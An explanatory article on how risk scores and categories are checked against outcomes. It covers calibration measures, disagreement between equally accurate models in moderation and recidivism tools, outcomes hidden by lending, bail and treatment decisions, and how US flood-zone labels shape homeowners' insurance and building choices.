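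Lu and colleagues also explain how vague forecasts can score better when calibration is measured in bins. Suppose there are 10,000 cases with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One forecaster reports every probability exactly, and another always says 50%. With 100 bins, the first forecaster has about 100 cases in each, and chance alone produces an average error of about 3 points. The second forecaster's cases all fall into one bin, where the error is about 0.3 points, so this forecaster appears ten times better calibrated despite knowing nothing about individual cases.

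An organisation could therefore lower its published error by making its scores coarser. Lu and colleagues avoid this by adding up the gaps in each bin, squaring the total and summing over the bins. Under this measure, no forecaster can expect a lower error than one who reports the true probabilities.

### Labels that don't state a probability

All of these measurements compare an observed frequency with a stated probability, so they cannot test a label with no probability attached, such as Kentucky's "moderate". Outcomes can still show that such labels are in the wrong order, for example if moderate-risk defendants miss court more often than high-risk ones, but this tests only the ranking. Suppose that low-, moderate- and high-risk defendants miss court at rates of 5%, 20% and 45% one year, and at rates of 15%, 40% and 70% a few years later. The order is the same and no label has become false,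 but a judge who learned what the labels meant in the first year would now underestimate the risk in every category.

Defining each label as a range helps somewhat, but a wider range can hide more error. If "moderate" means 10% to 30%, an observed rate of 40% shows that the label is wrong, but a rate of 11% or 29% does not.

### Labelling each case by its likeliest class

Labels can distort totals even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 voters a 30% chance of being Black and a 70% chance of being white, and 300 of them are Black. Adding up the probabilities gives the correct total of 300 Black voters. But if an analyst labels each voter with their most likely group, all 1,000 are counted as white, including the 300 who are Black.

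This problem occurs in American voter files. Many states do not publish voters' race, so campaigns and researchers rely on estimates based on details such as names and addresses. In *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) studied a widely used file from the data company TargetSmart, which gives both probabilities and labels for race. Most North Carolina voters state their race when they register, so the researchers could compare the labels there with about 6.4 million voters' own answers.

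The labels undercounted Black voters by 28.2% compared with the voters' own answers, a shortfall of more than 400,000 out of about 1.45 million. They overcounted white voters by 10.1%. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall in Black voters. The other 11.9 points came from giving each voter the most likely label, so correcting the probabilities' totals would not have removed them.

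For Asian voters, the two errors went in opposite directions. Summing the probabilities overcounted them by 10.8%, but labelling then lowered the count by 30.9 points, leaving an undercount of 20.1%. The final figure alone doesn't reveal that the probabilities were too high.

When Dong and colleagues labelled only voters with at least an 80% probability of belonging to one group, about a third of voters had no label, and the bias against minority groups increased. They recommend using the probabilities themselves where possible. Where a task requires labels, they suggest choosing them jointly, so that the number of people in each group matches the total implied by the probabilities. In North Carolina, choosing labels jointly reduced the combined gap between the groups' labelled and self-reported shares from 15 to 7.4 percentage points, while the share of voters labelled correctly fell only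 from 84.4% to 84.1%.

The joint method gives some people a label other than their most likely one, and it can give different labels to two people with identical probabilities. This seems acceptable for estimating turnout but would be hard to defend if a court used the label to decide how to treat someone.

### How grouping can make error measurable

Grouping seems to lose information, but there is a good argument that some grouping is necessary, because without it nobody can guarantee that a model is calibrated.

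To check a score of 20%, an analyst needs many cases with that score. If a model gives 10,000 people 10,000 different scores, such as 20.137% and 20.142%, the analyst has only one outcome for each score, so each observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. The analyst can only learn more by assuming that people with similar scores have similar risks. This is usually plausible, but it is an assumption about how scores relate to risk, which is what the analyst is trying to check.

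Suppose a model can give any score in a range around 50%. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026), any method of estimating the model's average squared calibration error will be off by at least 0.125 on average for some population, no matter how much data the analyst collects.

This number comes from comparing two imaginary populations in which everyone has a different score close to 50%. In the first, each outcome is a fair coin toss, so the scores are right and the squared error is 0. In the second, each score fully determines the outcome, but the outcomes change so irregularly from one score to the next that they look like coin tosses. Every score is about 50 points from the truth, so the squared error is about 0.25. Samples from the two populations look the same, so the analyst must give the same estimate for both. The best compromise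 is 0.125, which is wrong by 0.125 in each case.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) showed in *Distribution-free binary classification* that, without assumptions about the population, a recalibration method can guarantee good calibration with enough data only if its possible outputs could in principle be written as a list, instead of filling a continuous range. Sorting scores into bins meets this condition, but Platt scaling does not.

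If a method guarantees that a score is within 5 points of the true rate, then the score plus or minus 5 points is a confidence interval for that rate. Gupta and colleagues prove that when scores are continuous, an interval that works for every population must usually contain the outcome itself, which is 0 or 1. For a population of coin tosses, the interval would have to stretch almost from 0% to 100%, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

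Rossellini and colleagues proved a version of this result for limited data. Unless the outcomes are almost certain, a method that learns from n cases and guarantees low expected calibration error for every population must usually give most cases one of at most n² different scores. This limit allows a million scores for 1,000 cases, but it still excludes smooth formulas such as logistic regression, one of the most common ways to produce a risk score.

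A category's stated probability can be checked against outcomes because many cases share it. Suppose a court states that moderate-risk defendants have a 20% chance of missing court, and it records 1,000 outcomes. If 20% is correct, the observed rate will fall between about 17.5% and 22.5% in 95% of samples. The court can therefore check the figure to within a few points without assuming anything about how risk varies within the category.

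Estimating an accurate probability for each category requires data. The simplest method, histogram binning, gives each category the frequency observed in past cases. Kumar and colleagues first fit a smooth curve to all the data, then give each category the average value of the curve in that category. With B categories and a target error of ε, histogram binning needs a number of cases proportional to B/ε², while their method needs roughly B + 1/ε². For 100 categories and a target of 2 percentage points, histogram binning needs 250,000 cases and their method needs 2,600, ignoring constants and logarithms. When they recalibrated an image classifier with 1,000 images and 100 bins per class, their method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

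The method's guarantee is still relative to the fitted curve. If no curve of the chosen type fits the data well, some of the fitted curve's error can carry over to the categories, but an analyst can measure how much. Grouping also loses detail, since the safest and riskiest members of a category get the same number.

An analyst who accepts a mild assumption can avoid bins altogether. Chatterjee and Barber sort the cases by score and calculate how far each outcome is from its score, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They then multiply each difference by the next one in the list and take the average:

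(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Zᵢ)(Yᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ₊₁)

where Z is the score and Y the outcome. Neighbours have almost the same score. If scores in that range are too low, both differences tend to be positive, and if they are too high, both tend to be negative. In either case the product is positive on average. Chance differences are as likely to have opposite signs as the same one, so they average out.

The method would detect the error in the court's "moderate" category. Suppose the scores vary very slightly around 12% and 28%, so there are no ties. The average difference is +0.10 in the first group and −0.10 in the second, so the average product is about 0.01 in both. Its square root is 0.10, which is the ten-point error that the category's averages hid.

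On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the sum of all the rises and falls in the gap between score and true rate as the score increases. This shortfall is tiny for ordinary models with plenty of data, but can be large if the gap fluctuates a lot, as in the second coin-toss population. *V-ECE* (2026) also avoids bins, by training a second model to estimate outcomes from the scores.

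Grouping is therefore necessary only for a guarantee that holds in every possible population. An auditor who has individual scores and outcomes will often learn more from a method without bins, but an outsider who knows only the categories cannot use such a method.

### Checking calibration at the cut-offs

Decisions usually depend on whether a score is above or below a cut-off, so an auditor may not need to verify each score separately. Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure based on this idea, called Cutoff Calibration Error:

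Δ_Cutoff(f) = sup over intervals I of |E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}]|

The term 1{f(X) ∈ I} is 1 for cases with a score in the interval I and 0 for all others. For each interval, the formula takes the difference between the number of events and the number the scores predict, then divides it by the total number of cases. The error is the largest result for any interval ("sup", short for supremum, here means the largest value).

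In the court example, the range from 10% to 30% gives a difference of zero. But a range containing only the first group gives a 10-point gap for half the defendants, so the Cutoff Calibration Error is 5 points. The measure detects the problem because the auditor tries every range, including ones that split the official category.

This measure also gives an upper limit on the avoidable loss from decisions. Suppose the losses from a false positive and a false negative are scaled to add up to 1. Someone who acts whenever the score reaches the cut-off from the cost rule then loses, on average, at most 2Δ_Cutoff more than under the best rule that switches only once between acting and not acting as the score rises. On this scale, the average loss per defendant is 0.17 under the court's decisions and 0.15 under the best such rule. The avoidable loss is 0.02, below the limit of 2 × 0.05 = 0.10.

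The restriction to rules that switch once is mostly harmless. Rossellini and colleagues point out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. But because of the restriction, the measure can miss errors that alternate between many narrow ranges of scores, as in Kumar and colleagues' construction.

In practice, Cutoff Calibration Error also gives little weight to errors in small categories. If it is 1 point, the scores in a range containing half of all cases are off by at most 2 points on average. For a range containing only 2% of cases, the limit is 50 points. High-risk categories are often small, and a mistake in one can deprive someone of their liberty, so an auditor should check them separately.

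Unlike expected calibration error, the measure can be estimated from data without assumptions about the population. However, its proven margin of error at 95% confidence is wide, at about 22 percentage points with 10,000 cases, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 5 million cases. This is a worst-case limit, and estimates will often be much closer.

A related idea, threshold calibration, concerns whether decision-makers can predict the loss from their own mistakes. In the court example, the scores imply 72 false positives and 12 false negatives, for a loss of 72 + 4 × 12 = 120. The actual loss is 170. The category's average was exactly right, but it didn't help predict this loss because the court acted on only one of the two groups.

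Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, study this problem for continuous outcomes, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Let h[X](y) be the forecast probability that the outcome for case X is at most y. Threshold calibration requires that

Pr[h[X](Y) ≤ c | h[X](y₀) ≤ α] = c

for every y₀, α and c. For example, y₀ could be three days and α 60%. The hospital then looks only at patients whose forecast chance of leaving within three days is 60% or less. Among them, one in ten should leave before the forecast's 10% mark, half before its 50% mark, and so on. The same must hold for the patients above 60%, and for every other choice of days and cut-off. The forecasts therefore have to be calibrated separately for the cases in which the hospital acts and those in which it does not.

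Sahoo and colleagues prove that this condition is exactly what decision-makers need to predict their average loss correctly, whatever cut-off they use and whatever losses they assign to each decision and outcome. To achieve it, they repeatedly find the cut-off where calibration is worst and recalibrate the cases on each side. In a test with hospital records, this method brought predicted losses closer to actual ones than the other calibration methods did. On a standard protein dataset, ordinary calibration across all cases did not consistently help, but threshold calibration did. The decisions themselves led to about the same loss either way.

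Threshold calibration lets a hospital predict the average loss from its decisions, but it does not make those decisions better. Even a model that gives every patient the same forecast can be threshold-calibrated. The guarantee does not extend to individual patients. It also assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, which may not be true if a forecast leads a hospital to discharge someone earlier.

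### What a category needs to publish

Auditors need the individual scores for these checks, but defendants, borrowers and homeowners usually see only a category. They can still learn something about its calibration if they also have a probability and a record of outcomes. If a court states that "moderate" means a 20% chance of missing court, and then reports that 310 of 1,000 moderate-risk defendants missed court, anyone can see that the 20% was too low. People outside the court need both figures to see this, because the label alone gives them no rate to compare with the outcomes, and they can't check the 20% without the outcomes.

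If a category's stated probability exactly matched how often the event happened, that would support the number the public and the judge receive, though the individual scores in the category could still be wrong, since their errors could cancel. Grouping makes that number easier to check when each category has a stated probability and someone publishes how often the event happened, but it hides the error when either is missing.

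## What a label leaves out: disagreement between models and outcomes never recorded

Even when a category's stated probability matches its outcomes, a different model that the organisation could have trained might have put some of the people in another category. The match may also cover only the cases whose outcomes somebody could observe.

### Why equally accurate models give different labels

Two models that each label 90 of 100 loan applicants correctly will agree about everyone if they make the same ten mistakes, but will disagree about 20 people if they have no mistakes in common. Researchers call such conflicts between similarly accurate models **predictive multiplicity**.

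Conflicts are most common near the cut-off. If retraining a model typically moves a score by three percentage points and the cut-off is 40%, an applicant at 10% gets the same label every time, while the label of an applicant at 39% can easily change. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that found both this pattern and a disproportionate effect of the variation on people from minority groups.

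Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often models disagree about toxic posts. They made 40 versions of an existing language model for detecting toxic text, training each further on the same examples. They changed only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the examples. They discarded five versions that performed worse than a published reference model and tested the other 35 on four collections of labelled texts.

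For 34% of the texts, at least two of the 35 versions gave opposite labels, but two versions picked at random disagreed on only 8.3%. The first figure is much higher because a single dissenting version makes a text count as contested, so adding versions can raise that figure but never lower it. The average split on a contested text was about 14% to 86%, or roughly five dissenters on a panel of 35 judges. That is less even than Gomez and colleagues suggest when they compare the contested decisions to a judge flipping a coin.

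The texts were also unusually hard. The reference model was 83% accurate on the collection it was trained for, but only 58% to 68% on the other three, where a coin toss would get 50%. Ordinary posts would probably cause fewer conflicts. Still, 29% of the texts were contested even in the collection where the model did well. The versions disagreed more about texts that had divided human reviewers, but also about some on which the reviewers were unanimous.

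A model's labels can also depend on which past cases it learned from. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data, in which some past cases appear several times and others not at all. For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree:

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, B₀ the number that predict "no", and B₁ the number that predict "yes". With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all agree, 0.68 if they split 81 to 20, and just under 0.5 if they split 51 to 50.

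Cooper and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a widely used dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their labels depended almost entirely on which sample of past cases the model had learned from. On a census dataset for predicting income, most people scored above 0.9. A calibration check would not reveal this difference, because it evaluates one model at a time.

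Singh and Castillo (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that sorts prisoners in Catalonia into low, medium and high risk of reoffending, and used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring systems with similar accuracy. Two systems picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%.

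Two of Singh and Castillo's models disagreed 9% of the time, and about 30% of people were contested. The figures for toxic posts were almost the same, at 8.3% and 34%. Gomez and colleagues call arbitrary decisions "rampant", whereas Singh and Castillo call the disagreement limited, partly because they compare it with the most that was mathematically possible.

To find that worst case, suppose that r of K models are wrong about a person. Then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people, so average agreement is at least

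1 − 2[μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / (K(K − 1))

where μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and δ is the fractional part of μ. If each of 78 models were wrong about 30% of people, two of them could agree as little as 57% of the time. The Catalan models agreed much more than the worst case because they tended to make the same mistakes, even though they gave very different weights to the same facts about a prisoner.

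This is good news about the system as a whole, but it doesn't help a prisoner in the contested 30%. A prediction of reoffending looks the same whether all 78 models make it or only 40 do.

Platforms can now also give a general-purpose AI model a written policy instead of training a special classifier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested this with the policy of Bluesky, a social network. Each model kept 95–96% of its labels when the researchers changed how detailed the instructions were. But when two models disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different rules. For one pair, the correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.87 on posts where they agreed and 0.48 on posts where they disagreed. Some disagreements may therefore reflect different readings of the policy and not just chance.

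*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that moderation systems differed greatly in how they treated slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. It concludes that a platform cannot currently make its treatment of such posts consistent by choosing a better system. But the systems were not equally accurate, so some of the variation is error.

### Flood models that agree on totals but not on places

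Flood models can give similar counts of people at risk while disagreeing about which properties are at risk. Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024), in *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, compared First Street's model in Los Angeles County with PRIMo, a local model that has finer data on terrain, levees and drainage. The models gave similar estimates of the number of people at risk from the 1% flood, 495,000 for First Street and 425,000 for PRIMo. But they agreed on only 24% of the area that at least one model predicted would flood.

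The 24% leaves out land that both models show as dry, so it does not mean that they disagreed about three-quarters of all properties. First Street's flooded area was also 1.9 times as large as PRIMo's. Together, these figures imply that First Street's flooded area includes about 56% of PRIMo's, while PRIMo's includes only about 29% of First Street's.

The county totals are close because First Street's model shows more flooding than PRIMo in the foothills but less along the main flood channels, and these differences largely cancel out, as errors can within a risk category. For individual cities, the two models' estimates of people and property at risk typically differed by a factor of four or five. PRIMo also showed people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods as somewhat more exposed to the 1% flood than others, while First Street's data showed them as somewhat less exposed.

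Schubert and colleagues think PRIMo is probably more accurate, but say they cannot be sure. Two of them helped develop it, and there is little data on past urban floods with which to check either model. Los Angeles may also be an especially hard place to model, because it is dry, hilly and densely built. But models disagree elsewhere too. The researchers cite a 2017 comparison between FEMA's flood maps and the national model that First Street adopted. Measured in the same way, agreement was 55% nationally but only 23% to 33% in developed areas.

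### What to do about contested cases

An organisation could report the disagreement between models alongside the label. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conflict ratio, the share of similarly accurate models that give the less common label. If 70 of 100 models would reject a job applicant and 30 would accept them, the ratio is 0.3, out of a maximum of 0.5.

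Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that such a figure could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". Given that wording, a provider could argue that figures for groups are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not explain how to choose the specific persons, and that their proposal to check every affected person goes beyond what the Act currently requires of the organisations that use these systems.

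The conflict ratio depends on how the models were made. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which half the outcomes were pure chance, so a good set of models should have split evenly on those cases. When they trained 10,000 models on the same sample and varied only the settings, the models disagreed far too little. Just 200 models trained on resampled data came much closer to the expected level of disagreement. Gomez and colleagues changed only the random seed, so they may have underestimated how often toxicity models could disagree.

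Another option is to give no label when the models conflict. If Cooper and colleagues required a self-consistency of at least 0.75, almost half the people in the COMPAS data would get no prediction. Declining to predict avoids many mistakes. In the income data, a single model had an error rate of 17%. With the 0.75 requirement, the combined models had an error rate of only 8% among the people they labelled, and it would have been close to 40% among those they skipped. But someone still has to decide the skipped cases, and a human may not do any better.

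Singh and Castillo instead give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, because the law traditionally resolves doubt in the defendant's favour. They tested this rule on 1,881 people released in 2019. Compared with ordinary models of the same type, it raised accuracy from about 65% to 71% and cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28%, but the false negative rate rose from 17% to 31%. The rule works much like a higher cut-off, since it predicts reoffending only when every model does.

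Part of the improvement from choosing the lowest risk probably comes from a gap in the training data, as Singh and Castillo suggest. The researchers could include people released between 2015 and 2018 who had already reoffended, but had to leave out those who had not, because five years had not yet passed. As a result, 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the people in the test.

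This gap will close once five years have passed, but some outcomes never become known. Comparing models doesn't reveal the resulting errors, because models trained on the same incomplete records can agree on a wrong answer.

### Outcomes that the decision prevents

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. It therefore sees its false negatives, the approved borrowers who default, but not its false positives, the refused applicants who would have repaid. Judges face a similar problem, because a defendant in jail cannot skip a court date.

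Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, express this as

Y = D × Y*

Y* is 1 if a defendant would miss court or be arrested again after release, D is 1 if the judge releases them, and Y is the recorded outcome. Y is 0 for everyone kept in jail, regardless of what they would have done if released.

An analyst can avoid these false zeros by training a model only on released defendants. But the model then estimates E[Y* | X, D = 1], the risk among *released* people with characteristics X, while the judge needs E[Y* | X], the risk among everyone with those characteristics. These risks can differ if judges also respond to things not in the data, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing.

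This can hide calibration error. In a made-up example, a lender has 10,000 applicants and refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is 15% or more.

| Applicants | Score | Decision | Would default, per 100 | Defaults the lender sees, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5% | Approved | 5 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 20% | Refused | 12 | No loans, so no data |

The lender's dashboard compares scores with outcomes for approved loans and shows that the predicted and actual default rates are both 5%. The model looks calibrated, but its scores are eight percentage points too high for a fifth of the applicants. Collecting more data on approved loans would not help, because the data would include nobody from the refused group.

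The error leads to wrong decisions. Suppose the lender chose 15% because a default costs it 17 units and turning away a good borrower costs it 3. At a true default rate of 12%, refusing an applicant costs an average of 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 units, and approving one costs 0.12 × 17 = 2.04. By its own standards, the lender should approve all 2,000. Refusing them costs it an extra 0.6 units each, or 1,200 units in total, and 1,760 people who would have repaid don't get a loan.

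If 30% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the score of 20% would also have been wrong, but the lender would still have been right to refuse them. The error would matter only if the lender raised its cut-off above 20% and began to approve these applicants.

The lender also learns about its mistakes unevenly. If a group of approved borrowers defaults more than expected, the lender sees the losses and can start refusing similar applicants. If a refused group becomes safer, nothing in the lender's own loan records changes. Correcting only the errors it can see will therefore tend to make the lender too cautious.

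### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lenders can try to infer how refused applicants would have behaved, which is called **reject inference**. The simplest method extends the pattern among approved borrowers to refused applicants. In the example above, this may be how the model arrived at 20%. The method can also err in the other direction and underestimate risk. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper, and a loan officer approves the 50 who seem most reliable in person. If 5 of those 50 default, the lender might infer a 10% risk for the other 50. But if the officer judges people well, the true risk for the refused applicants is higher than 10%.

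Some refused applicants borrow from another lender, and their repayment records are more direct evidence. But these records cover only the people that lender accepted. If it charged more interest, some borrowers may have defaulted because their payments were higher.

Approving a few refused applicants at random avoids these problems. If the lender in the example approved 100 of the 2,000, it would see about 12 defaults on average, instead of the 20 that the model predicts. If the true rate were 20%, 12 or fewer defaults would occur only about one time in forty, so even this small test would be good evidence that the scores are too high.

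If the scores are right, a test that approves 100 people with a 20% default risk would cost the lender about 100 units more than refusing them, which is small compared with the 1,200 units it is losing. The lender must choose these people at random, because if staff pick the most promising applicants, it again learns only about people who seemed safe. A random test can also harm borrowers who take on debts they cannot repay. Releasing randomly chosen high-risk defendants would be much harder to justify, since other people could get hurt.

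In New York City, courts assign bail judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Arnold and colleagues use this natural experiment to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone. Suppose three judges have the following records.

| Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 16% |

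The misconduct rate rises by 3 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives a misconduct rate of 22%. This also gives an estimate of the risk among people the most lenient judge detains. This judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 80 commit misconduct. If releasing all 100 would lead to 22 cases, the 20 people in jail would account for the other 9, so their risk is about 46%.

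The method is weakest in the gap between the most lenient judge's release rate and 100%. If risk rises faster among the last few defendants, a straight line will underestimate it. Arnold and colleagues therefore also suggest fitting curves, but nobody can observe which shape is right. The comparison also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, which could be false if, for example, lenient judges also order more supervision. The method estimates averages for groups, so it can be used to audit a model but not to determine what a particular detained person would have done.

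In one such audit, Arnold and colleagues tested a machine-learning model for racial discrimination. They wanted to compare white and Black defendants who would behave equally well if released, which requires knowing about the people in jail. Among defendants of one race who would not commit misconduct, the share whom the model recommends for release is

(T − ρ) / (1 − μ)

where T is the share of all defendants of that race whom the model recommends for release, μ is the share who would commit misconduct, and ρ is the share to whom both apply. For example, if these are 73%, 22% and 13%, the model recommends release for 60 of the 78 well-behaved defendants in every 100, or 77%. Court records show T directly, and the comparison between judges provides estimates of μ and ρ.

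When the model was set to release 73% of defendants, the city's average rate, it recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations, even though the researchers had not given it data on race.

An analyst can also use lenient judges' records to test a stricter policy without extrapolating. The analyst takes the people a lenient judge released, picks out those a model would have detained, and checks what they actually did. This method cannot test a policy more lenient than the judge's. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) call the underlying difficulty the "selective labels problem" and consider how to compare algorithms with human decision-makers despite it.

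### When treatment hides the risk

Hospital records usually show whether a patient survived, but treatment can change that outcome. When it does, the records show how dangerous the condition was with treatment, not how dangerous it would have been without it.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues searched death rates for signs of treatment cut-offs in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025). They used records of pneumonia patients from 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s, and of intensive-care patients at a single hospital over three decades. Their model estimates a separate risk curve for each measurement while adjusting for the others. Without treatment, risk should change smoothly as a blood test result worsens, so a sudden jump or drop at a round number suggests that doctors start treating patients differently there.

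Among the pneumonia patients, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, yet in the most recent intensive care data, the risk of death was highest for patients with moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and fell sharply for those with even higher levels. The use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. The risk probably fell because the sickest patients received treatment that worked, which could also have helped some patients with lower levels.

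Suppose that patients just below a cut-off receive no treatment and 12% of them die, while patients just above it receive treatment and 8% die. Because the two groups were almost equally ill, the difference suggests that earlier treatment might save up to 4 in every 100 patients just below the cut-off. Hospitals can make this comparison because they have outcomes for patients on both sides, but a lender that refuses everyone beyond its cut-off has no repayment outcomes for the people it refused.

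A model trained on these records could score patients as low risk because their treatment worked. In the pneumonia data, patients with a history of asthma had about 20% lower odds of dying, probably because they received more aggressive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent attention might withdraw the care that had lowered their risk. The scores would look well calibrated on past records, and the error would show up only after the hospital changed its treatment.

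Earlier intensive-care data showed jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60. These have since become smoother, but the jump at 80 remains. Lengerich and colleagues warn that some apparent jumps may come from sparse data, and that only prospective studies could show that the cut-offs themselves affect survival. They would keep simple clinical scores, which help staff make quick and consistent decisions under pressure, but they recommend that hospitals regularly check whether the cut-offs are in the right place.

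## How people read a category: flood zones and risk labels

The 1% line on US flood maps is another round-number cut-off, and a homeowner can easily mistake it for the border between danger and safety. If each year is independent of the last, a home with an annual flood probability p has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

| Annual chance | Chance over 30 years | Side of the line |
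|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% | Outside |
| 0.9% | 24% | Outside |
| 1% | 26% | Inside |
| 5% | 79% | Inside |
| 10% | 96% | Inside |

Two homes with annual flood chances of 0.9% and 1% differ by only about two percentage points in their chance of flooding over a 30-year mortgage, but only the second is in the high-risk zone, where the owner may have to buy insurance. The moderate-hazard label covers annual chances from 0.2% to 1%, which amount to 6% to 26% over 30 years. The range inside the high-risk zone is even wider.

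A zone based on probability also leaves out how bad a flood would be. *Mismeasuring Risk* (Mulder, 2021) cites estimates that one foot of water above the first floor causes about $17,000 in damage on average, and three feet causes about $33,500. Two homes with the same chance of flooding can therefore face very different losses.

The US Congressional Research Service (2019) warned that the boundary of a flood zone may lead people to believe that risk changes abruptly there and that homes outside the zone are safe.

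### Claims from outside the high-risk zone

Almost one-third of claims to the federal flood insurance programme between 2014 and 2024 came from outside the mapped high-risk areas, according to FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Program Media Toolkit* (2025). FEMA's consumer website gives the figure as 32%. The Congressional Research Service put the share at about 20% in 2019, while Insurance Journal's *77% of At-Risk Homes Outside FEMA Zones Have No Flood Insurance* (2025) put it at roughly 40%. The toolkit's figure is the best one to use because FEMA runs the programme and states which years the figure covers.

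Flood maps can be correct even if a third of floods happen outside the high-risk zone. *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) cites an estimate that about 6% of US properties are in that zone. Suppose that six of every 100 homes are inside the zone and have a 2% annual chance of flooding, while the other 94 have a 0.06% chance. On average, 32% of the floods would happen outside the zone, even though every home is on the correct side of the line and a home inside is more than 30 times as likely to flood.

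Claims also leave out uninsured homes. About half of homeowners inside the zone have flood insurance, compared with 2% outside it, so the share of flooded homes that are outside is probably higher than the share of claims. Dividing the claims by these insurance rates would put more than 90% of flooded homes outside. That is probably too high, because owners outside the zone are much more likely to buy insurance if their risk is higher, according to earlier research cited in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024).

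### What homeowners infer from the line

Mulder used mistakes in the maps to investigate whether owners learn about their risk from the map or would know it anyway. FEMA draws the line by comparing the height of the ground with the height of the 1% flood. Older maps relied on poor elevation data, which left some low-lying homes outside the zone. In the early 2000s, laser surveys began to provide cheap and accurate measurements, and FEMA moved many of these homes into the zone as it revised its maps.

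An owner whose home moves into the zone normally learns that the risk is high and has to pay more for insurance. From 2015, however, owners of newly mapped homes could still buy insurance for two years at the cheaper rate charged outside the zone. Their premiums then rose by about 15% a year. In the areas Mulder studied, premiums had averaged $530 outside the zone and $1,330 inside.

Within a year of a map change, the number of policies on homes newly mapped into a flood zone roughly doubled relative to homes in the same areas that stayed outside it, while premiums had risen by less than 5%. Some owners then dropped their policies as their premiums increased. After five years, premiums were 45% higher and the relative increase in policies had shrunk to 55%.

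The premium freeze removes most of the effect of price, but it does not isolate the effect of information, because many mortgage lenders must require insurance inside the zone. Mulder therefore surveyed homeowners in 950 of the most flood-prone coastal zip codes in spring 2021. The estimates use only 702 of the 2,167 completed surveys, mainly because many respondents lived more than a mile from the line or gave no address that matched property records.

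Owners whose lender required insurance said how likely they would be to buy it without the requirement, and only those who answered "somewhat likely" or "extremely likely" counted as voluntary buyers. After adjusting for demographic differences, voluntary insurance was 24 percentage points more common inside the flood zone than outside. Adjusting for each home's height relative to the flood reduced the gap to 18 points. It fell to 14 points when Mulder used two independent flood models and the distance to the zone boundary to correct for errors in the height data. Owners outside the zone were therefore less likely to buy insurance than owners inside with similar risk, even though premiums outside were about 60% lower.

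The owners' beliefs differed too. Those inside the zone put their chance of flood damage in the next ten years about 7 percentage points higher than owners outside with similar risk did. This is a large difference, since a home exactly on the line has a 9.6% chance of flooding in ten years. Owners inside were also 12 points more likely to expect their risk to grow over the next 30 years. Among owners outside, 18% wrongly thought their ordinary home insurance covered floods, twice the share inside.

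People may not know what they would do if their lender stopped requiring insurance, and those who chose to live inside the zone may differ from their neighbours in ways the survey did not measure. But data on map changes suggest a similar result. After excluding involuntary buyers and allowing for the full rise in premiums, Mulder calculates that being mapped into the zone raises voluntary insurance by about 15 points.

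A wrong label can also affect how people build. Raising a new house by two feet adds 1% to 5% to construction costs, while lifting an existing one can cost more than $100,000, so a builder who leaves a house low because the site seems safe makes a choice that is hard to reverse. Mulder compared homes built inside the flood zone with homes that FEMA moved into it later, using about 100,000 policies and large floods between 2010 and 2019. Within the same neighbourhood and flood, both groups were equally likely to have a claim, but claims were about 14% larger for homes that were outside the zone when they were built. The gap was widest for the newest homes. Homes built inside the zone were two to three times as likely to have raised foundations.

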